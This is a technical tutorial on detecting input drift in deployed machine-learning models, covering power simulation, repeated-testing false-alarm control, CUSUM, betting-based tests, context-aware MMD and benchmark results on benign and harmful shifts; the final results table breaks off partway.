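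Readable descriptors make an alarm easier to explain than embeddings do, since the team can see, for example, that requests for spreadsheets have doubled. But descriptors can only reveal changes in properties that someone thought to include. A new version of the labelling model could also change the labels when the traffic hasn't changed, so the team should relabel the reference data whenever it updates that model.

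### Estimating power before deployment

No representation or test is best for every shift. In the simulations in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), KS tests, MMD, KL divergence and the earth mover's distance (the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another) all had false-alarm rates between 3% and 6%, but each did well on a different type of drift. The practical way to choose a test is to simulate the shifts one is worried about on one's own data and count how often each candidate detects them.

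*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) is a simple model for such an experiment. It raised the ages in census records by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, then tried five detectors on batches of 50 to 500 records, running the statistical tests with and without a Bonferroni correction. Because the shifts are expressed in years, a team can easily judge whether missing a five-year change would be acceptable.

A general version of the procedure has these steps:

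1. Split data from a normal period into a reference sample and a separate pool. Fit any representation on other data.
2. Draw samples from the pool without altering them, run the test on each, and count the alarms. The rate should be close to α or below it.
3. List the shifts to worry about, such as a broken sensor, a new customer group or a field recorded in the wrong unit.
4. Alter samples from the pool accordingly, at several strengths and for several fractions of the inputs.
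5. For each strength, fraction and sample size, draw many altered samples and record the share that trigger an alarm. This share is the estimated power.
6. Choose a representation, test and sample size that detect the smallest important shift often enough, for example 80% of the time.

The check in step 2 can reveal problems with the data. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers had assumed to be equivalent. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. If one set had been the reference sample and the other the pool, this difference would have affected every result.

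The team can find the smallest important shift by running the deployed model on altered inputs whose outcomes are known and noting where its error exceeds the tolerance. This works when the alteration doesn't change the correct outcome. For example, recording an applicant's income in the wrong unit doesn't affect whether the applicant repays.

A rough calculation helps to choose which sample sizes to simulate. Suppose a lender monitors 20 features with KS tests and a Bonferroni correction, using 10,000 reference applications. It wants to detect a fault that records monthly income in place of annual income, which makes the affected incomes lower than almost all others. If the fault affects a fraction f of applications, the largest gap between the reference and new cumulative distributions is about f. The test then has at least an even chance of raising an alarm when f is about 13% with 200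 new applications, 6% with 1,000 and 3% with 5,000.

The number of repetitions matters too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* used five random seeds for each setting, which is enough to show broad patterns but not to measure power accurately. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, a study that applies a nearest-neighbour test to text, give the usual 95% margin of error for an estimated power p̂ from R repetitions:

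p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R).

If a test detects the shift in three of five runs, its estimated detection rate is 60%, plus or minus 43 percentage points, whereas 320 detections in 400 runs give an estimate of 80%, plus or minus 4 points. The pool has to be much larger than each sample, or the samples will overlap heavily and the runs will be less informative than the formula assumes.

If examples of the shift already exist, the team can draw from those instead of simulating it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) did this with language models, comparing how uncertain their word-by-word predictions were in hallucinated and other text. For 80 combinations of model and dataset, it ran KS tests on subsamples of 50 to 10,000 tokens, the pieces of words these models process. Power generally rose with sample size, but for some combinations it was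 still below 100% at 10,000 tokens. The median gap between the two distributions was only 0.10, and a KS test needs about 370 observations in each sample for a 50% chance of detecting a gap that small.

All of this happens before deployment, so a team can try any number of representations and tests without raising the false-alarm rate of the one it chooses. The estimated power applies only to the shifts the team simulated, so a team can add a second test of a different kind, with the threshold corrected for running two tests, to get some protection against other shifts.

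The required sample size also determines how long the team has to wait. If the simulations show that the test needs 5,000 inputs and the model receives 500 a day, the first full sample takes ten days to collect. A representation that needs only 1,000 inputs for the same power would shorten the wait to two days.

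## Testing a stream day after day

A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a test run once, but a monitor repeats its test. If the input distribution never changes, a daily test at α = 0.05 raises about 18 false alarms a year. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) warns that repeated testing without an adjustment causes unacceptable rates of false alarm, particularly if each alarm leads a team to retrain a model or examine the data.

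Designers of monitors therefore work with the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. For independent daily tests, this is 1/α days, or 20 days at α = 0.05. A team that can tolerate one false alarm a year would set α = 1/365, or about 0.0027. In a comparison of two means, keeping 80% power at this threshold takes nearly twice as many inputs a day as at α = 0.05. The chance of at least one false alarm within the year is still 63%, because 365 days is only an average.

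Daily tests are rarely independent, since they usually share a reference sample. Suppose a test compares means, and the reference sample is the same size as each day's sample. If the reference mean is two standard errors from the true mean, the test raises a false alarm on about 22% of days. Averaged over all possible reference samples, the rate is still 5%, but the alarms cluster. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 51%, compared with 79% if the tests were independent. But a team with an unlucky reference sample gets far more than the average of 18 false alarms a year. Using a much larger reference sample reduces the problem.

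Overlapping windows create another kind of dependence. If a monitor tests the latest 1,000 inputs after every new input, consecutive windows share 999 inputs, so a test is likely to raise no alarm if the previous one raised none. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, explain that a constant threshold then produces too many false alarms soon after the first window fills and too few later. Methods that ignore the correlation can go orders of magnitude longer between false alarms than their users intended. The threshold is then too high, so real changes take longer to detect.

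Their solution is to simulate the monitor on reference data and give each test its own threshold, chosen so that each test has a probability α of a false alarm if there has been none so far. The average run length is then close to 1/α tests. With a window of W inputs, the thresholds vary only over the first W tests, so the simulation can be short. The method needs a large reference sample because some inputs must be set aside for the simulated stream.

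### Fixed and sliding reference windows

The reference sample can stay fixed, slide just behind the deployment window, or grow to include all the data before that window. Cobb and colleagues consider a fixed reference the most useful for detecting when new data differ from a model's training data.

A sliding reference can miss slow drift because it drifts too. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a week, and applicants' average income rises by 0.002 standard deviations a day. This week's mean then differs from last week's by 0.014 standard deviations. At α = 0.05, a test comparing the two weeks raises an alarm about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected with no drift. Against a fixed sample of 1,000 applications from the first week, the difference reaches 0.14 standard deviations after ten weeks, and the test detects it 88% of the time. After a year, average income is 0.73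 standard deviations above its first-week level, but the weekly comparison still raises an alarm only about 6% of the time.

After a permanent but harmless change, such as the launch of a product for younger customers, a test against a fixed reference can trigger an alarm every week until someone replaces the reference sample. With a one-week sliding reference, the same change affects the comparison for two weeks at most. A team could use a fixed reference to measure the distance from the training data and a sliding one to find sudden changes, adjusting the thresholds to account for running two tests.

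The length of the window matters when inputs follow a cycle. Suppose businesses make up 40% of a bank's customers on weekdays and 10% at weekends. A seven-day window always includes five weekdays and two weekend days, so its share is always 31%. A six-day window has a share of 30% or 35%, depending on which day it omits, and a one-day window swings between 10% and 40%. A window that matches the period of the cycle averages it out, which makes other changes easier to notice.

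Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, used this effect to look for a leak in a water network. Water demand varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, which changes the pressure in the pipes. Comparing consecutive one-day windows of pressure readings with MMD flagged the weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. They also show that it is possible to construct data streams whose changes are missed by detectors that compare pairs of windows.

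### CUSUM and the delay before an alarm

Separate tests on separate windows discard evidence. If Monday's and Tuesday's inputs both look slightly unusual, neither test may raise an alarm, even if the two days together would justify one. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. It needs the distribution p before the change and the distribution q after it. Each input x gets a score s = log [q(x)/p(x)], which is positive if x is more likely after the change. The total W starts at zero, and after each input

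W = max(0, previous W + s).

CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

For example, suppose the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to 0.5. The score is then 0.5x − 0.125. Before the change, it averages −0.125, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, it averages +0.125, and the total climbs. If negative totals were not reset to zero, a long quiet period would build up a deficit that the total would have to make up after the change.

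That average rise per input is the KL divergence KL(q‖p), so the total takes about h/KL inputs to reach the threshold. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) gives a lower bound of eʰ on the average run length. Setting h to the log of the desired run length therefore guarantees it, and

delay ≈ ln(run length) / KL(q‖p).

For a run length of 1,000, h is 6.9, and the delay for a half-standard-deviation shift is about 6.9/0.125 = 55 inputs. Raising the run length to a million only doubles the delay, to about 111 inputs. Halving the shift divides the KL divergence by four, which quadruples the delay.

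The delay of 55 inputs is a cautious figure because eʰ is only a lower bound on the run length. By a standard approximation, a threshold of h = 6.9 gives an actual run length of about 14,000. A threshold of 4.3 is enough for a run length of 1,000 and reduces the delay to about 31 inputs.

The following table compares this CUSUM with one-sided tests on separate windows. Every monitor has an average run length of 1,000 inputs and is given the distribution before the change. The CUSUM is tuned for a shift of 0.5, and the shift happens at the start of a window.

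| Monitor | Delay, shift of 0.25 | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 5 inputs | 229 | 69 | 14 |
| Windows of 25 inputs | 105 | 35 | 25 |
| Windows of 100 inputs | 113 | 100 | 100 |
| CUSUM | 95 | 31 | 12 |

Short windows are slow to detect small shifts, and long windows are slow to detect large ones because they have to fill first. The best window length therefore depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance. A window of 25 detects a shift of 0.5 almost as fast as CUSUM does, but takes twice as long as CUSUM to detect a shift of 1. CUSUM has the shortest delay in all three columns, although its score is designed for only one of them.

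### CUSUM when the new distribution is unknown

Users of a drift monitor seldom know q, and with complex inputs they don't know p either. CUSUM can instead use a score that doesn't require probabilities. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos monitor the errors of a model that predicts or reconstructs the inputs. Their score is the squared distance of each error from the normal average, minus the normal variance and a small constant, so it is negative on average until the errors change. The constant is half the smallest rise in average squared distance that the user wants to detect.

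Their formula for the threshold guarantees a minimum run length for any independent errors within a given range, but it leads to long delays in detection. If errors lie between −1 and 1, the guaranteed run length is 1,000 and the smallest rise to detect is 0.1, the threshold is 276. After a rise of that size, the total grows by 0.05 per input, so an alarm takes about 5,500 inputs. A user with plenty of normal data could simulate the false-alarm rate instead and would probably find that a much lower threshold is enough.

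Other tests compute the score with a kernel. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) compares incoming inputs with a stored reference sample and derives bounds on the run length and the delay. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) computes the MMD between the reference sample and each new block of inputs, subtracts a constant, and adds up the results. This version of MMD includes each input's similarity to itself and is never negative, so without the constant the total would grow even if nothing had changed. The method is designed for inputs that depend on recent ones, as long as the dependence fades with time.

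Other online kernel detectors use windows. *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) describes the scan B-statistic, which divides the reference data into blocks and compares each with the latest block of inputs. The statistic is the average of the squared MMD values divided by their standard deviation. Online kernel CUSUM computes this statistic for windows of several sizes, so the user doesn't have to choose one size. NEWMA compares two running averages, one of which discounts old inputs faster than the other.

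Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, propose a detector that needs neither a window length nor a reference sample. After each input, it compares the latest 2 inputs with everything before them, then the latest 4, the latest 8, and so on. A recent large change stands out in the short comparisons, and a small change that has lasted for a while stands out in the long ones. After a million inputs, this still takes only about 20 comparisons. Random Fourier features reduce each block to an average list of numbers, so the detector can merge old blocks without storing their inputs. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun compare the requirements of the four detectors:

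| Detector | Needs reference data | Needs a window length | Work per new input grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic | Yes | Yes | N W² |
| Online kernel CUSUM | Yes | Yes | N W² |
| NEWMA | No | Yes | r |
| Online RFF-MMD (the new detector) | No | No | r log n |

N is the number of reference blocks, W the window length, r the number of random features and n the number of inputs so far. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun also prove that their detector's delay is within logarithmic factors of the best any method can guarantee.

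A detector that needs no reference data suits a new service that has none, but it can only find changes within the stream. If a model's inputs differ from its training data from the first day and then stay the same, the detector will miss the difference. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun offer an extension that uses historical data.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 will eventually raise a false alarm. A stricter guarantee limits the probability that a monitor ever raises one. Online RFF-MMD can provide either guarantee, depending on its thresholds.

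The simplest way to get the stricter one is to divide α among all future tests. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos give test number t the share

αₜ = 6α / (π²t²).

These shares add up to α even over infinitely many tests, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α, whether or not the tests are independent. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.03 for the first test and about 0.0000002 for the 365th. For a comparison of means, reaching 80% power on day 365 requires more than four times as many inputs as it would with a constant threshold of 0.05.

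Betting is often more efficient. Suppose a gambler starts with €1 and bets on each new input at odds that would be fair if the input distribution hadn't changed. If it hasn't, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches €20 is at most 1/20. A test that raises an alarm at €20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if someone checks it after every input and stops whenever they like. The wealth at any time is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

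Suppose the customer segments from earlier, A, B and C, have reference shares of 50/30/20, and the gambler suspects a move to 20/60/20. Each customer multiplies the wealth by the ratio of their segment's suspected share to its reference share, which is 0.4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If the shares haven't changed, the average factor is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the gambler is right, the log of the wealth grows by KL(q‖p) = 0.233 per customer on average, so it takes about 13 customers to reach €20.

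When both distributions are unknown, the gambler can pair each new input y with an unused reference input x. The bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ [f(y) − f(x)],

where f takes values between 0 and 1 and λ lies between −1 and 1. If p = q, then f(x) and f(y) have the same average, so the bet is fair for any f and λ chosen before seeing the pair. A rescaled witness function from earlier data is a natural choice for f, because it is designed to have different averages in the two samples. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos mention a method in which neural networks place the bets, but object that retraining them at every step is too slow for fast streams.

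A single bet is slow to detect a change that comes late. Over 100 ordinary customers, the log of the gambler's wealth falls by about 25, and after the move to 20/60/20 it takes about 120 customers for the wealth to reach €20. CUSUM avoids this delay by restoring the wealth to €1 whenever it falls below that. But these resets make a false alarm inevitable, so CUSUM guarantees only an average run length, which is the average number of customers before a false alarm. With an average run length of 1,000, it would detect the same move after about 30 customers, no matter when it happened.

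None of these guarantees covers a common follow-up to an alarm, in which an analyst searches the data for the date when the inputs seem to have changed, then runs an ordinary two-sample test on the data before and after it. Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026), in *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, warn that this leads to a severe loss of control over false alarms, because the analyst used the same data to choose the date. By a rough calculation, if the analyst picks the split with the largest difference in means from the middle 70% of a long, stable series, a test at α = 0.05 reports a change about 40% of the time. One remedy is to estimate the date from part of the data and run the test on the rest.

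### Inputs that vary with the time of day or the weather

The tests assume that the inputs in each sample are independent draws from one distribution. Inputs from the same day rarely are, because they share that day's weather, news and customers. Suppose a delivery company receives 1,000 orders a day, and the weather makes the average order size vary from day to day with a standard deviation one tenth that of individual orders. Compared with a large reference sample covering many days, an ordinary test of means at α = 0.05 raises an alarm on about 55% of days, even though nothing unusual is happening. With 10,000 orders a day, it raises an alarm on about 85% of days, because the larger sample makes the test more sensitive to the weather's effect.

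A simple correction is to treat each day as a single observation. The company can compute the test statistic for each of, say, 100 ordinary past days, and raise an alarm only if today's value is higher than the values for 95 of them. This works if the past days cover the normal range of weather, but it makes the test less sensitive to every other kind of change.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) instead lets users specify which conditions, or context, may vary. Its example is a model that processes wildlife photographs. The training data include photographs from both day and night, so a batch taken at night differs from them even if nothing is wrong. The owner doesn't want an alarm every evening just because the photographs are dark and show only wolves and owls, but would want one if owls began to appear in daytime photographs. The null hypothesis is therefore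 that, for every context that occurs in deployment, the inputs have the same distribution given that context as in the reference data.

When the context is simple, the user can compare new data only with earlier data from the same context. In the bank example, businesses made up 31% of customers over a whole week and 10% at weekends. Against the whole reference sample, a normal Saturday with 10% looks like a shift, while a Saturday with 31%, which is very unusual, looks normal. Comparing Saturdays only with earlier Saturdays avoids the false alarm and detects the unusual day.

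When context is continuous or has many dimensions, there may be no exact matches. Cobb and Van Looveren's method handles this as follows:

1. Record the context of every reference and deployment input, such as the time or the temperature.
2. Set aside some of the deployment inputs, for example 25%, and keep only their contexts.
3. For each of these contexts, compute a weighted version of MMD² in which inputs with similar contexts count most. Average the results.
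4. Train a classifier to estimate, from context alone, the probability that an input belongs to the deployment sample.
5. Randomly relabel the inputs as reference or deployment using those probabilities, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times to get a p-value.

Ordinary shuffling would not work in step 5 because it would spread night photographs evenly between the two groups, while the real deployment sample contains only night photographs. Relabelling with the classifier's probabilities keeps most night photographs in the deployment group.

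In simulations, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms when the range of contexts narrowed even slightly, while the context-aware test kept the intended rate. Selecting reference inputs with matching contexts and then running an ordinary MMD test also worked fairly well when the context was a single number, but it failed in an experiment on ImageNet photographs, where the context was a model's predicted probabilities for six groups of classes. The context-aware test had more power than ordinary MMD when the photographs changed in only one or two of those groups, and similar power when three or more changed.

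The choice of context determines which changes the test ignores. Suppose a bank uses its fraud model's score as context. If the share of payments with high scores doubles, the test raises no alarm as long as those payments resemble earlier ones with high scores. The bank may want this, but then it has to monitor the share of high scores separately. The method also can't assess contexts that are missing from the reference data. A delivery company whose reference sample covers only the summer has nothing to compare with the first snowy day.

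### A production-scale benchmark

Pullu and colleagues tested several detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's live recommendation system. They divided it into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. The table had no usable outcomes, so they created a label. At first, the label was positive if a collection of products visually resembled the product it was based on, which was true for about 22% of rows. Starting 60% of the way through the table, some labels instead followed a rule based on text similarity. They tested sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring changes, each in a strong and a weak version.

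The injected change was a concept shift, which altered the relation between the inputs and the label but left the inputs unchanged. The tests could detect it because the label was one of the 11 columns they compared. A test on the inputs alone would have had no injected change to detect, so the results mainly show how well the methods handle a very large table.

| Test | Blocks with injected change that triggered an alarm | Other blocks that triggered an alarm |
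|---|---|---|
| KS test on each column | 100% | 100% |
| KS test on random projections | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD | 100% | 98.4% |
| MMD with random Fourier features, strong changes | 80.4% | 3.2% |
| MMD with random Fourier features, weak changes | 0% | 3.2% |

The first three rows cover strong and weak changes together and use default thresholds. These tests raised an alarm on almost every block, so their alarms carried no information. Exact MMD had worked as expected on the image benchmark, but Pullu and colleagues suspect it failed here partly because they chose the bandwidth separately for each block, from small subsamples.

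Pullu and colleagues used this table to calibrate the threshold for the version of MMD with random Fourier features. They computed the statistic for the 29 blocks before the change in one scenario, took the 99th percentile, rounded it up, and used that threshold in all eight scenarios. Among the strong changes, the test detected 95% of affected blocks when the change was sudden, 83% when recurring, and 71% when gradual or incremental.

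The false-alarm rate of 3.2% is uncertain, and it is partly an in-sample estimate because it includes the calibration blocks. It reflects one alarm among 29 or 38 unaffected blocks in each scenario, and for one alarm in 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17.2%. One block had unusual inputs in every scenario, with collections 19% larger than average, and its statistic was about 20 times the mean before the change. Pullu and colleagues consider an alarm there correct because the difference was real. The same block largely determined the threshold, which probably made the test less sensitive.

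This may help explain the failure on weak changes. At full strength, a weak change raised the share of positive labels from about 22.0% to 22.5%. With 2.75 million rows in a block and 100,000 in the reference sample, a direct comparison of the two shares would detect that difference about 99% of the time if rows were independent. However, ordinary differences between blocks might also trigger alarms in such a comparison. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once and did not test changes of intermediate strength, so the smallest change the method can detect is unknown.

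The benchmark also leaves out the variation over time that makes daily monitoring difficult. Pullu and colleagues ordered the rows by a scrambled version of each collection's identifier instead of by date, so each block mixes weekdays, weekends and seasons. To calibrate a monitor for daily use, a team would need to repeat the exercise with its own data in order of arrival.

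## When inputs shift and performance holds

If outcomes still depend on inputs as they did before, an input shift changes a model's overall error only by moving inputs between regions with different error rates. In the three-segment example, the model errs on 5% of customers in A, 5% in B and 25% in C. When the shares move from 50/30/20 to 20/60/20, 30% of customers shift from A to B, which has the same error rate. Overall error stays at 9%, although PSI is 0.48, nearly twice the usual cut-off for a substantial change.

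Under covariate shift, only the first sum in the error identity remains:

change in error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x).

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, a study of monitors for models of tabular data, rewrite this kind of sum with the ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x). It becomes the average of (r − 1)e over the old inputs. Since r averages 1 over those inputs, this is the covariance between r and e:

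change in error = Cov(r, e) = correlation × SD(r) × SD(e),

where SD is the standard deviation over the old inputs. SD(r) measures the size of the shift, and its square is the chi-square divergence that approximates PSI. SD(e) measures how unevenly the model's errors are spread, and is 8 percentage points here. The product of the two is the largest change in error that a shift of that size could cause. The correlation depends on whether the inputs that became more common are the ones the model gets wrong.

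| New shares | PSI | Largest possible change in error | Actual change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/60/20 | 0.48 | 5.5 points | 0 |
| 33/19/48 | 0.37 | 5.6 points | +5.6 points |
| 40/30/30 | 0.06 | 2.1 points | +2.0 points |
| 60/30/10 | 0.09 | 2.1 points | −2.0 points |

The move to 60/30/10 lowers the error because it replaces difficult customers with easy ones. The move to 40/30/30 raises the error by the same amount. With the segment kernel, MMD² is 0.02 for both moves, so a test based on that distance cannot distinguish an improvement from a deterioration.

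### Changes that do not reach the model's outputs

A feature can also shift without affecting a model's predictions because the model doesn't use it, like the currency of a payment in the earlier fraud example. A test on all the features may still raise an alarm. The error rate stays the same as long as the unused feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the features the model uses.

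Neural networks can also have unused internal directions. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example with two public models that detect diseases in chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into 1,024 numbers, which its last layer combines into 18 outputs. Seven of the outputs were effectively inactive because their weights were so close to zero. With 11 active outputs, there are 1,013 independent directions in which the 1,024 numbers can change while every output stays the same.

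Badea and colleagues moved the representations of 2,000 X-rays in such a direction, by three distances for each model, and then ran MMD tests on samples of 200. A test on a compressed version of the representation raised an alarm in all six cases, and a test on five of the outputs raised none. The outputs had changed only by rounding error. The shifts' MMD values fell within the range that ordinary changes to the images produced.

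The 30 ordinary changes included blur, rotation and lower contrast. Across both models, the representation test detected 97% of these changes and the output test detected 52%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the representation lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

The researchers also examined whether the size of a shift predicts how much it harms the model. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Three measures based on the model's outputs predicted the rise in this score significantly better than assuming an average rise, but neither measure of change in the representation did. MMD on the representation best predicted two other kinds of harm, a loss of ranking ability and a loss of accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the best signal depends on which kind of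 performance the user cares about.

The images came from a public collection, and both models fell short of the minimum quality the researchers had set in advance. Two better models with different designs gave the same result: the representation test raised six alarms and the output test raised none. When the researchers deliberately changed these two models' outputs, the representation test missed all six changes, while the output test detected the four larger ones. The representation test is therefore not just a more sensitive version of the output test.

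### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, a test detects shifts that are too small to change the error noticeably. The KS test illustrates this well because its threshold limits the effect on error. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% at the lowest values of a feature to 25% at the highest, never falls in between, and doesn't change over time. The change in overall error is then at most the KS gap multiplied by 20 points. The following table applies this to α = 0.05:

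| Inputs in each sample | Gap needed for an alarm | Equivalent shift in a normal feature's mean | Largest change in error at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 standard deviations | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.05 standard deviations | 0.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.015 standard deviations | 0.12 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 standard deviations | 0.04 points |

If incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000, the last row corresponds to a change of about €100 in the average.

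Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out that in practice a test of exact equality always rejects eventually, because no two real distributions are identical. A failure to reject doesn't establish equality either, since the samples may have been too small. Both problems come from the null hypothesis p = q. A user can replace it by choosing a distance D between the distributions, such as MMD, and a tolerance θ. There are two ways to do this:

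- A tolerance test, which the literature calls a robust test, has the null hypothesis D ≤ θ. It raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that the difference exceeds the tolerance.
- An equivalence test has the null hypothesis D ≥ θ. Rejecting it means there is good evidence that the distributions are close.

Suppose a group's share of customers was 20% in the reference sample and is 20.3% in the deployment sample, and the user would accept a change of one percentage point. With a million customers in each sample, an ordinary test rejects equality with a p-value below one in a million. The tolerance test does not reject, and the equivalence test shows that the change is within the tolerance. With 500 customers in each sample, none of the three tests rejects. The ordinary test reports "no drift detected", as it would if nothing had changed, while the equivalence test shows that there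 are too few data to conclude anything.

Drug regulators and manufacturers have long used equivalence tests to compare cheaper drugs with established ones. Liu and Gandy extend these tests to whole distributions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and offer two ways to set the threshold. One uses a normal approximation, which can lead to distributions being judged equivalent too often when the tolerance is small. The other resamples the data, which controls this error better but gives the test less power.

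The hard part is choosing the tolerance, θ. Liu and Gandy suggest calculating the smallest tolerance that gives the test a chosen power. That tolerance depends on the amount of data, but a monitoring team usually wants it to depend on the consequences of the shift. A tolerance on MMD also can't allow the harmless move to 20/60/20 in the first table while flagging the harmful move to 40/30/30, because MMD² is 0.18 for the harmless move and 0.02 for the harmful one.

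A team with labels for its reference sample can use the error rates to set a better limit on drift. In the three-segment example, SD(e) is 8 points, so a team that can accept a 2-point rise in error can set a limit of (2/8)² ≈ 0.06 on the chi-square divergence. As long as the error rates within the segments are unchanged, no shift below that limit raises error by more than 2 points. Shifts above it may or may not be harmful, so the team still has to investigate any alarm.

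### A benchmark with benign and harmful shifts

Tolerance tests deal with trivial differences, but many benign shifts are large. Nguyen and colleagues collected 14 datasets with known shifts and recorded which shifts reduced a model's accuracy. They studied TabPFN and TabICL, two prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which train once on millions of synthetic tables. A user supplies labelled examples and new rows, and the model predicts the new rows' labels without further training. For images and text, other networks first converted each input into an embedding.

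| Dataset | Reference data | Deployment data | TabPFN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | |
| Adult | Census records of men | Census records of women | 82.0% → 91.4% |
| Diabetes | Emergency admissions | Planned admissions | 88.6% → 90.9% |
| Amazon | Reviews by some customers | Reviews by other customers | 64.5% → 63.0% |
| Credit | Cardholders with university education | Cardholders with graduate education | 84.7% → 81.9% |
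| Folktables | Residents of one US state | Residents of another | 79.9% → 76.8% |
| Bank | Sales calls, May to August 2008 | Sales calls, October and November 2008 | 90.2% → 85.9% |
| CelebA | Blond men, non-blond women | Non-blond men, blond women | 95.2% → 90.8% |
| **Harmful** | | | |
| CivilComments | Comments that mention no identity group | Comments that mention one | 91.8% → 84.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from three hospitals | Tissue images from another hospital | 95.3% → 86.4% |
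| Waterbirds | Birds on their usual background | Birds on the opposite background | 98.8% → 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test set | Newer test set, collected by the same method | 79.5% → 67.0% |
| UCI Heart | Patients in Cleveland | Patients in Hungary | 82.4% → 66.8% |
| PACS | Photographs | Paintings, cartoons and sketches | 99.8% → 72.0% |
| Covertype | Forest at 2,000 to 2,500 metres | Forest above 3,000 metres | 90.4% → 6.9% |

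Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. They derived this cut-off from a conservative bound on sampling error for 1,280 inputs, not from a judgement about how large a drop matters. The drops on Bank and CelebA were just below it. Bank's drop was about 4.4 points, with an ordinary margin of error of 2.5 points, so accuracy very probably did fall. A bank that tolerates a drop of at most 4 points would want an alarm for it.

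They compared 15 existing detectors with their own, called CALD. Each detector computed a score for batches of 128 inputs, with a threshold set so that 5% of unshifted batches would trigger an alarm. They repeated this with ten random seeds, using 50 unshifted and 50 shifted batches each time. The next table gives the percentage of batches with benign shifts that triggered an alarm, so lower is better. The averages are simple means across the datasets.

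| Detector | Adult | Diabetes | Amazon | Credit | Folktables | Bank | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 100 | 36 | 22 | 45 | 47 | 100 | 37 | 55 |
| Entropy | 100 | 39 | 20 | 39 | 50 | 100 | 61 | 58 |
| Energy | 100 | 100 | 23 | 100 | 14 | 58 | 96 | 70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 29 | 100 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31 | 41 | 13 | 8 | 28 | 95 | 58 | 39 |
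| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| ViM | 100 | 90 | 13 | 100 | 37 | 87 | 19 | 64 |
| KS, class probabilities | 100 | 60 | 25 | 24 | 29 | 98 | 36 | 53 |
| KS, embeddings | 100 | 100 | 24 | 33 | 34 | 100 | 51 | 63 |
| MMD | 100 | 100 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46 | 83 |
| Classifier test | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 90 | 68 | 100 | 91 |
| GradNorm | 100 | 56 | 15 | 99 | 22 | 73 | 40 | 58 |
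| GradOrth | 17 | 23 | 17 | 31 | 14 | 98 | 54 | 36 |
| GAIA-Z | 100 | 93 | – | 99 | 20 | 71 | – | – |
| WeiPer | 82 | 83 | 11 | 100 | 33 | 83 | 19 | 59 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0 | 92 | 8 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 73 | 53 |
| CALD with TabICL | 0 | 100 | 13 | 24 | 58 | 100 | 3 | 43 |

On the harmful shifts, a higher number is better:

| Detector | Civil-Comments | Camelyon17 | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 | UCI Heart | PACS | Covertype | Average |
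|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 100 | 97 | 100 | 96 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Entropy | 100 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 77 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Energy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 66 | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32 | 43 | 18 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 51 | 40 | 52 | 67 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 95 | 97 | 10 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
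| ViM | 23 | 54 | 18 | 15 | 93 | 70 | 100 | 53 |
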